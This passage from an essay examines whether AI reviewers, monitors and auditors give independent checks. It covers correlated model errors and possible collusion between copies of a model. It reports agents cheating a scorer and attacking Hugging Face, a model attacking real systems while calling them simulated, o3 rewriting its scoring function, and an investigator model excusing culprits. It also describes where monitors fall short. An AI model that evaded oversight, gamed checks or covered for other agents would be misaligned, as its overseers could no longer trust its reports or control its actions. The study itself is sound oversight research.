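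The formula describes how much an average varies, and it is a poor guide to how often every reviewer misses the same fault. Suppose three reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 faults, and each pair has 40 misses in common. If those 40 are the same faults for every pair, all three reviewers miss them. If they are different faults for each pair, no fault gets past all three. The formula gives the same answer in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and tests for the effect in practice. All 67 models in the study, from 21 developers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Because the models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, some of the 17 problems may have a faulty answer key, so the excess is probably real but its size is uncertain.

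### Thirty copies of one model

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) is the most direct measurement of copies. It uses Fermi questions, which ask for a quantity people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a city drinks in a year. Fifteen models answered 529 of these questions in teams of 2 to 30 copies, giving about 2.5 million answers. Each copy answered before seeing any other copy's answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured each error in powers of ten and averaged each team's estimates on that scale.

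Two answers from the same model had errors that correlated at 0.906. On any single question, though, the copies' answers behaved like independent draws scattered around the same wrong value. If the right answer is 1,000 and a model's answers center on 30,000, the average of thirty copies will be about 30,000. Using teams of thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had had the same scatter but been centered on the truth.

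All fifteen models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion weights, and anyone can download those weights. Fortuna and Bertalanič had switched off the models' extended reasoning. The correlation also varied with the questions, falling to 0.733 on a set of 15 questions about objects in containers. So 0.906 shows how high the correlation can get, but we can't assume the same figure for the strongest current systems.

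A copy may do better at reviewing work than at answering questions, because checking can be easier than doing. In a fresh conversation, the models that Khullar and colleagues tested could evidently recognize failures that they had been unable to avoid. Copies with identical weights are certain to share a blind spot only where writing and checking depend on the same missing knowledge.

### Models from different developers

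Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so using a reviewer from another company is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Accuracy increased agreement more than sharing a developer did. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer added about two percentage points of agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than five.

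Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This judge marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar good models are. Goel and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance and divided the result by the largest possible excess over chance. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other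 developers in the same group.

In one experiment, nine models marked the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a Qwen model, passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (on the multiple-choice version, it scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

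Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced. So did *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro dropped questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. This suggests that models share more of their errors than people do, but the comparison is loose because the human figures come from separate research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because if three sensible forecasters all put a 30% chance on an event and it happens, all three are off by 0.7.

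*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers on 400 pairs with a known preference. The three were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Ten judges built from five small models were right 63% of the time, and their errors correlated at about 0.2. Each strong judge made only about 32 errors, and any pair that the benchmark labels wrongly would make good judges look wrong together. On a second test, about safety, the three strong judges were right 71% of the time and their errors correlated at 0.60.

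Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of verdicts and write no text. Both kinds graded the same essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against written criteria. The researchers took the 84 errors each decision model was most confident about and checked whether three language models repeated them. The three repeated 96.0% of one model's errors and 86.5% of the other's, where independent errors would have produced 50.3% and 47.9%. These were the vendors' cheaper models, but the more expensive ones repeated nearly as many, at 94.8% and 79.8%. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Several people had graded the work for 72 of the first model's 84 errors, and they had disagreed among themselves on 62 of those.

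Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items that had each been labeled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Each of the three most closely correlated pairs consisted of models from different developers.

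The effective numbers are comparable only roughly, because the tasks differ:

| Panel | Average error correlation | Independent reviewers it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| 30 reviewers as alike as two different small models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
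| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges built from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that the errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while those of the weaker models correlated at about 0.90. But in Kohli's data, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. Sixty-two tasks is a small sample, but the conflict suggests that the correlation between two models depends on what people ask them to do.

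### Why models err alike

Copies of an AI have the same weights, so their answers to the same prompt differ only because each word is chosen partly at random.

Models from different companies may make the same mistakes for several reasons. They learn from much of the same public text, including its misconceptions, and their developers train them to follow instructions in similar ways. Some models also learn from the output of others. Rao and Callison-Burch tested one decision model whose maker had trained it on labels written by GPT-5.6 Sol. A cheaper model from the same family as Sol was among the language models that repeated the decision model's errors.

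More capable models may also make more similar mistakes partly because progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones. Suppose a model gets 20 questions wrong, five of which every model gets wrong. If its successor gets eight wrong, including four that every model gets wrong, the shared part of its errors has grown from a quarter to a half. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes that individual errors disappear faster as capability grows. It cites Kim and Goel as support, so it restates their trend more than it explains it.

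Researchers have weakened a few of these explanations. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions raised similarity only slightly, and that a different internal design, Mamba, might not be enough to make models err differently. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute to it. Hossain and colleagues tested that idea by training three small models further on human preferences, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But light additional training of small models is a poor approximation of what large developers do. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key, flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, and found that removing them changed the shared error little.

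None of the studies identified the cause. Shared text, shared training methods and ambiguous test items would all produce the same pattern, and separating them would require building models that differ in only one respect. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest other possible causes, such as reading the criteria too literally, being reluctant to award top marks, and not knowing unwritten conventions that the human graders followed.

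### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Human certifiers also make the same mistakes as one another, and the best-known evidence comes from software. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the versions determines the output. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

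Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified antimissile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

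Programs written at different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and each time a program from California failed too. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves the common misconceptions. The second suggestion resembles the explanation for why better models make similar mistakes.

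Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Still, the programmers were all students, most with less than a year of programming experience outside their courses, and the programs were short.

Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that human reviewers are not independent, but they are closer to it than copies of a model are. By the formula for effective numbers, the experiment's 27 programs were worth about 18 independent ones, while thirty copies of a small model were worth 1.1. This comparison favors the programmers, because their failures were so rare that even ten times as many shared failures as independence would predict barely changes the average. The tasks were also very different, since the programmers wrote code and the model estimated quantities. Still,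 most of the programmers' failures were not shared, whereas most of a copy's error is shared by every other copy.

### Where an independent opinion can come from

The easiest way to try to make copies of a model err differently is to vary their instructions, but this does very little. Rewording Kohli's prompt or making the models' answers more random left the effective number of independent judges, out of nine, at 2.2. Asking the models to reason in writing first lowered it to 1.9. In the tests of Fortuna and Bertalanič, more randomness changed a team's error by about 1%. Giving each agent a different method for breaking down the problem reduced the error by 4.6%, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of things they tried.

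Letting copies of an AI discuss their answers makes their agreement a misleading sign of accuracy. After three rounds of debate, the copies in a team disagreed 93% less, but the error they shared had not changed.

Using another developer's model does help, though less than one might expect. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is the closest test for reviewing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. One review by a fresh instance of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Claude review raised the total to 64, while a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85.

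That is a large difference, but the study was small and had several weaknesses. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The program that matched reviews to the planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have missed some errors that Claude found. GPT-5.4 did much better than Claude on the tutorials but slightly worse on the code that Claude had written. A cheaper Gemini model was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

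A reviewer that flags more errors does not necessarily improve the work more. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers flagged the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right, and accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from another model family flagged fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy, with 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

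There is a trade-off here between how accurate models are and how independent their errors are. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of the strongest models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small ones. This is partly because the small models made so many errors. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of that mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

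People are the available reviewers who differ most from an AI. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs, though this doesn't show that both were right. Kohli estimated that ten human labelers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the estimate for the nine models. That comparison favors people because the correct label was whichever one most of the human labelers chose, so a mistake shared by most of them could not be counted. Spiro found that the topics on which human forecasters went wrong before ChatGPT existed resembled the models' weak topics. There were only five topics, but if the pattern is real, the models picked up some of their blind spots from people, and a human reviewer will not catch those.

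Independence is easier to measure in AI models than in people. Hossain and colleagues recommend giving candidate judges a small set of items with trusted answers and recording which mistakes they share. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items. A developer can run this kind of test on every available model and use the results to choose reviewers. An aviation authority could in principle have all its inspectors judge the same 200 designs, but that would take years.

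Testing can reveal shared faults that are common enough to turn up in a sample. For very rare failures, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Their argument is relevant again because people have begun using language models to write many versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports. If one model writes all the versions, they could all return the same wrong answer, and a vote among them would not catch it.

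## Whether copies of an AI side with one another

When copies of a model outvote the correct answer because they share a mistaken belief, they are all being honest. But a copy reviewing another copy's conduct could also see exactly what happened and still falsely report that it found no problem.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records and notes in its log that it has "removed old test data". Another instance of the same model reviews the log and reports no problem. The reviewer may not have realized that the records were real. It may have known they were real but, after reading the note, decided that the deletion was reasonable housekeeping. Or it may have recognized a serious mistake and left it out of its report to protect the other agent. Only the last case is collusion, in which the assessor and the assessed act together to hide a fault.

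A copy reviewing another copy's work may fail to report a fault because it can't see it, because a note it was given misled it, or because it is hiding the fault on purpose. The developer receives the same report in all three cases. A reviewer with different knowledge can catch the fault in the first case, and withholding the note helps in the second. Neither does much about deliberate hiding, because the copy already knows what it is leaving out.

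### Telling the three apart

One report rarely reveals which failure produced it, but repeating the review under changed conditions might. These are the results one would expect:

| Change to the review | Reviewer can't see the fault | Reviewer accepts the culprit's account | Reviewer hides the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the culprit's explanation | Still misses it | Reports it | Stays quiet if it can tell whose work it is |
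| Explain why the act was harmful | Learns something and reports it | Changes its mind, perhaps after some argument | Denies it or plays it down |
| Promise that the answer is private | No change | No change | Becomes more candid |
| Attribute the act to a rival's model | No change | Little change | Reports it |

A reviewer that suspects it is being tested could behave as an honest one would, so these checks can expose concealment but can't rule it out.

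During an Anthropic security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real outside systems while repeatedly describing them in its reasoning as simulated. Anthropic later ran the transcript past a monitor built on another Claude model, Opus 4.8, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, actions and results. So the monitor could recognize the acts well enough, but Mythos 5's reasoning had led it not to flag them.

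Copies of the instance that carried out the attack also did better when they hadn't inherited its account of what was happening. Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the same evidence that the model had received during the attack, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The original instance had clearly said so about only 1%. As with the patches that models rated in fresh conversations, what was already in the context affected the judgments more than the weights did.

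Seeing the reasoning can still help reviewers. In another of Anthropic's incidents, which involved an unreleased research model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't identified the harm in its written reasoning. Reviewing a transcript both with and without the reasoning takes twice the computing, but a large gap between the two results is a useful warning.

The evidence of deliberate concealment is weaker. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask Mythos 5 about possible real-world harm, the model admitted the possibility 13% of the time. That rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, as one would expect if the model were holding back. But Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The questions were also about Mythos 5's own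 conduct, so the answers don't show that it would cover for a copy.

### Why human conspiracies break down

People who hide something together usually have separate interests. Each can be punished alone, might gain professionally from another's disgrace, and has to worry about what the others will do. Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union exploit that worry. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape the penalties the others face.

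A small example shows how little distrust it takes. Two engineers have hidden a fault, and each will keep a bonus worth 4 if nobody finds out. There is a 30% chance that the regulator discovers the fault anyway, which costs each of them 10. Staying silent is therefore worth 4 − 3 = 1 on average. An engineer who confesses first gives up the bonus and avoids the penalty, which comes to 0, and leaves the other with −10. So if they trust each other completely, both stay silent. If each thinks there is a probability q that the other will confess, silence is worth

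(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10 = 1 − 11q

and that falls below 0 once q is more than 1/11. A suspicion of about 9% is enough to break the agreement.

Whether a copy of a model has reason to confess a hidden fault depends on whether the copies share goals as well as weights. If two copies both want the fault to stay hidden and neither cares what happens to itself, neither gains anything by confessing. Offering leniency then gives them no reason to confess, unless the developer can find a reward for disclosure that the model would value. The copies may also be less suspicious of each other, because each can guess what the other will do by considering what it would do in the same position. Neither has a career to advance by exposing the other.

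If twenty people know a secret and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 36% chance that all of them keep it. If the twenty were copies of an AI that always made the same decision, the chance would be 95%. Human colleagues fall somewhere in between, because they have the same employer and fear it. Several Boeing representatives knew about the pilot's ten-second response, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

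But copies with the same weights don't necessarily share goals, and they don't always make the same decisions. Two instances with different tasks might each favor its own task, which would restore some of the rivalry. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested this unintentionally.

### Loyal agents, and one that declined

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for information that would help them cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 95% of the agents were instances of an unreleased OpenAI model, and about 5% were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures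 come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

METR noticed no agents taking what others had learned while giving little back, although each had its own task to pass. Some even volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One that still had a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned that it had almost no chance of passing anyway. Agents also understood very terse messages from one another, which METR suggests may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This could make collusion between copies harder to detect than collusion between people, who generally have to be more explicit.

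Loyalty wasn't the main motive, though. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 21 a wish to help their peers. An AI sorted the motives, and METR didn't have time to check its work closely. A researcher also told METR that the agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate with other agents. If so, they may have helped one another because training rewarded teamwork, and unrelated models with similar training might have done the same.

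The agents also quarreled. Some ignored requests to leave shared work alone, one suspected that somebody "reckless or malign" had altered its files, and another considered keeping a discovery from the group. More importantly for an assessor, some objected on ethical grounds. One agent judged another's actions malicious and decided not to take part. A different agent asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to get access to a dataset. It dropped the idea after another agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed it because it would mean manipulating an outsider.

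Similar splits occur elsewhere. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) describes experiments in which some agents refused an instruction to collude and others given the same instruction complied. The experiments tested monitors that look for collusion in a model's internal activity. These mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude, not that it had decided to. A re-created version of one published monitor, AcMAS, flagged 88% of the agents that colluded and 85% of those that refused.

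Copies can disagree with one another, which weakens the argument that they would conspire together. But the agents that disagreed in the OpenAI incident voiced their disagreement only to one another. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans and found between three and six, none of which did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to reach a person and didn't look for one, and others raised the matter with the group of agents instead.

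If 700 people had joined the attack, each with an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that nobody told would have been below one in a thousand. The comparison is a little unfair because the agents, unlike employees, had no obvious way to complain. It still suggests that a developer shouldn't count on a large number of copies to produce a whistleblower.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as investigator

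The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. A small minority of the culprits were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were other OpenAI models. The investigators couldn't question the unreleased model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

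Sol made ordinary mistakes that had nothing to do with loyalty. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. One of its searches for tampered transcripts missed a case that the investigators knew about. METR thought that a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody could have read the material in six days without AI.

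More troubling, METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive in its write-up. When the investigators had another instance of Sol review the episode, it suggested that the first write-up might have made the act sound *too* serious, because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents, and might have believed that the project's owner approved as well. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compared this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed to the job.

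A copy gave the second opinion and made the account worse, which is a good reason not to treat two reviews by one model as confirmation. Both reviewers seem most likely to have accepted the culprit's account. Sol clearly saw the act, since it described it, and it justified the act as the culprit might have. METR noticed no specific lie by either instance or elsewhere in the investigation, and it had no specific evidence that either instance had played down the deception on purpose.

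METR couldn't rule out deception, though, and wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie. It was concerned because other instances of Sol had knowingly cooperated in the misconduct, and because reading about the misconduct might have made the instances doing the analysis more likely to think of colluding with other agents.

If Sol sided with the agents it assessed, that would cast more doubt on its reassuring findings than on its many unfavorable ones, since a loyal assessor has little reason to invent misconduct. For example, METR reports that agents reasoned very often about evading automatic checks but only rarely about evading humans, and this result came from searches that Sol carried out. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and the company's own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far. This gives the result some support, although it comes from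 the developer. Sol's reports would look much the same if it had disclosed the agents' obvious misconduct and hidden only the worst.

Having a model from another company read the same transcripts would have helped to settle this. If it had described the malicious change just as mildly, that would have suggested that models in general are easily swayed by a well-told story. If it had described the change more harshly, partiality would have been more likely but not proven, since the other model might simply be better at investigating.

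### Claude's search of Claude transcripts

In September 2026 Anthropic published a much larger search, using its own models to look for misconduct by other Claude models. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The error was in choosing which transcripts to read, and Anthropic discovered it because an outside body was about to examine the records.

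Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four is encouraging but is only weak evidence of how many others Claude might have missed. If Claude overlooked 40% of serious incidents, it would still find all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). That chance drops to 5% only at a miss rate of about 53%. The four were also the cases Anthropic knew about when it planned the wider search, so they may have been easier to find than other kinds of incidents.

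These incidents show little sign of Claude protecting related models. Anthropic tested its Opus 4.8 monitor on three of them and concluded that it would have caught two. In the third, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions once the reasoning was removed. A monitor looking for an excuse to stay quiet might also behave that way in the third incident, but it would be odd for it to report the other two.

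Anthropic's staff had made a mistake similar to the monitor's. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. In September it attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. People can also adopt the culprit's view of a fault, especially when they are in a hurry. METR has since agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

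### Auditors with an answer key

Neither METR nor Anthropic had a complete list of the misconduct in its transcripts, so neither could measure how much its AI reader missed. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used transcripts that human reviewers at METR had already labeled. The auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson set the threshold so that each auditor flagged 5% of innocent transcripts.

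At that setting, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The sandbagging was somewhat artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning, so the results may not carry over to a model that underperforms without being told to.

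Catching more cases means accepting more false alarms. On 9.2 million transcripts like those that Claude reviewed, a 5% error rate would produce about 460,000 false alarms, far more than people could check by hand. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, but not suitable when it is important to catch nearly every case. A developer that certifies its own work often does need to catch nearly every case, because a single serious incident can make its certificate false.

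In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that scored its work so that it would always pass. Every auditor called this cheating, including those from OpenAI. This counts against the idea that auditors simply side with models from their own developer, but o3 had openly described the trick in its reasoning, so an auditor would have had to ignore that description to excuse it.

Two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Cybersecurity filters may have caused these refusals, rather than any reluctance to inform on other AI systems. METR had trouble with Sol at first because of OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, which the company then switched off for the investigation.

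Low scores can mislead in the same way. *How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI investigators, which gives 70% of the marks for the findings they cover and 30% for the quality of their summary. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 51.5%, although it switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 partway through many runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% and the newer GPT-6 Astra only 38.4%. Astra scored lower partly because it was worse at choosing which findings to put in its report, but its score could be mistaken for a sign of collusion.

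Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model judges its own company's models fairly. With labeled transcripts, researchers could test this directly by comparing how often an auditor misses misconduct by its own developer's models with how often it misses the same kinds of misconduct by other companies' models. They could then check whether those companies' auditors show the reverse pattern. If every auditor misses the same cases, those cases are probably just hard to detect.

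## Liability and reputation: what a signer can lose

A false certificate harms somebody, whether the assessor missed the fault or hid it. Human signers may share in that harm by losing money, a license, their liberty or their good name. A copy of a language model has none of these to lose, which seems like a simple reason to trust its word less than a person's.

Liability, the duty to pay or suffer a penalty for harm, helps people who rely on certificates. It compensates anyone harmed by a false certificate and gives the signer a reason to take care. It also lets others infer that the signer believes the claim, because few people would risk a career on a statement they doubted.

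Compensating victims only requires that someone with enough money is liable, and for a large harm that is rarely the signer. How carefully the work is checked, and whether others have reason to believe the certificate, depend on the signer's own choices. Suppose an extra day of checking costs an engineer $1,000 and lowers the chance of a missed fault from 3% to 1%. The checking pays for itself if a false certificate would cost her more than $50,000, because a reduction of 2 percentage points in that risk is then worth more than $1,000.

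What others can infer from her signature depends on the same loss. Suppose she cares only about her own gain, earns b by signing, and loses L if a false certificate comes to light, which happens with probability c. If she privately puts the chance of a fault at p, she signs when b is greater than p × c × L, which means

p < b ÷ (c × L)

Suppose a signer gains $5,000 by signing and loses $500,000 if her certificate is found to be false. If every false certificate is discovered, her signature shows that she puts the chance of a fault below 1%. If only one in ten is discovered, it shows only that she puts the chance below 10%. If she had nothing to lose, she would sign whatever she believed.

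An instance of a model that declares its own program sound seems to be in that last position. The argument against relying on its word has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Part of a human certificate's value comes from what the signer stands to lose.
2. An AI has nothing that anyone can make it forfeit.
3. So an AI's certificate lacks that part of the value.

An AI system has nothing to lose by signing, but its certificate lacks the assurance that liability provides only if nobody else can bear the loss in its place. A certificate can also have value for other reasons. People trust a thermometer, which has nothing to lose, because it is accurate and has no reason to misreport. Stakes matter most when the signer is tempted to sign whether or not the work is good. An AI system has no bonus to protect, but unlike a thermometer, it can come out of training inclined to seek a passing grade by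 any means, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to cheat their scorer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on how much a signer's incentives matter. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor that they choose and pay.

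The regulator could decertify any of these auditors who filed false reports and void their reports on other plants, but it thought audit reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, usually less than the cost of taking and analyzing the samples, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half receiving 52,500.

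Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The approximate results for all pollutants together were:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when remeasured | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, or false reports of compliance | 29% | 5% |

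If auditors rarely failed readings that were within the limit, then those under the old system passed about two thirds of the readings that were over it, compared with about one in seven under the reformed system. Many of the false readings were also suspiciously close to the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the old system's audit readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the remeasured ones.

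Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported violations more often at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants under the reformed system also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of punishment by the regulator.

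This supports the premise that stakes matter, but the threat of losing certification was not enough by itself. Auditors faced that threat under both systems, and it had not stopped them from inventing readings. The reform made discovery more likely, and it also meant that auditors no longer risked losing a client by reporting honestly. Duflo and colleagues can't separate these effects, because every plant in the reformed group got all the changes. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution in that group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to its trend. That suggests the money mattered by itself, but the researchers hadn't randomized that change.

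An AI instance can't lose a client. In Gujarat before the reform, an auditor with nothing at stake might well have been more truthful than the auditors the plants hired. But the company that sells the AI does have clients, and some of them would presumably prefer a favorable report.

### The only Boeing employee to face charges

If human certifiers seldom face consequences for false assurances, their certificates have less of an advantage over an AI's than the argument from liability and reputation implies. The 737 MAX is a useful test because the harm was enormous and the public record is unusually full.

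Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. He did not certify on the FAA's behalf, but the agency relied on what he told it when it decided how much training pilots would need. Prosecutors alleged that in November 2016 he learned of an important change to MCAS and withheld it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, the FAA then deleted every mention of MCAS from its report on the airplane, so airline manuals omitted it too. Forkner faced up to 20 years in prison on each count of wire fraud.

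A jury acquitted Forkner in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation, Koenig (2022) reported in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Prosecutors had stressed that more extensive simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane. They also had an internal message in which Forkner said he had unknowingly misled regulators. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change, and that company and FAA officials had made him a scapegoat. One juror called the matter a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to the magazine Flying, which also reported that Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges.

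The jury may well have been right. If so, the case shows how a company can give a regulator a dangerously incomplete picture even if no one person told a provable lie.

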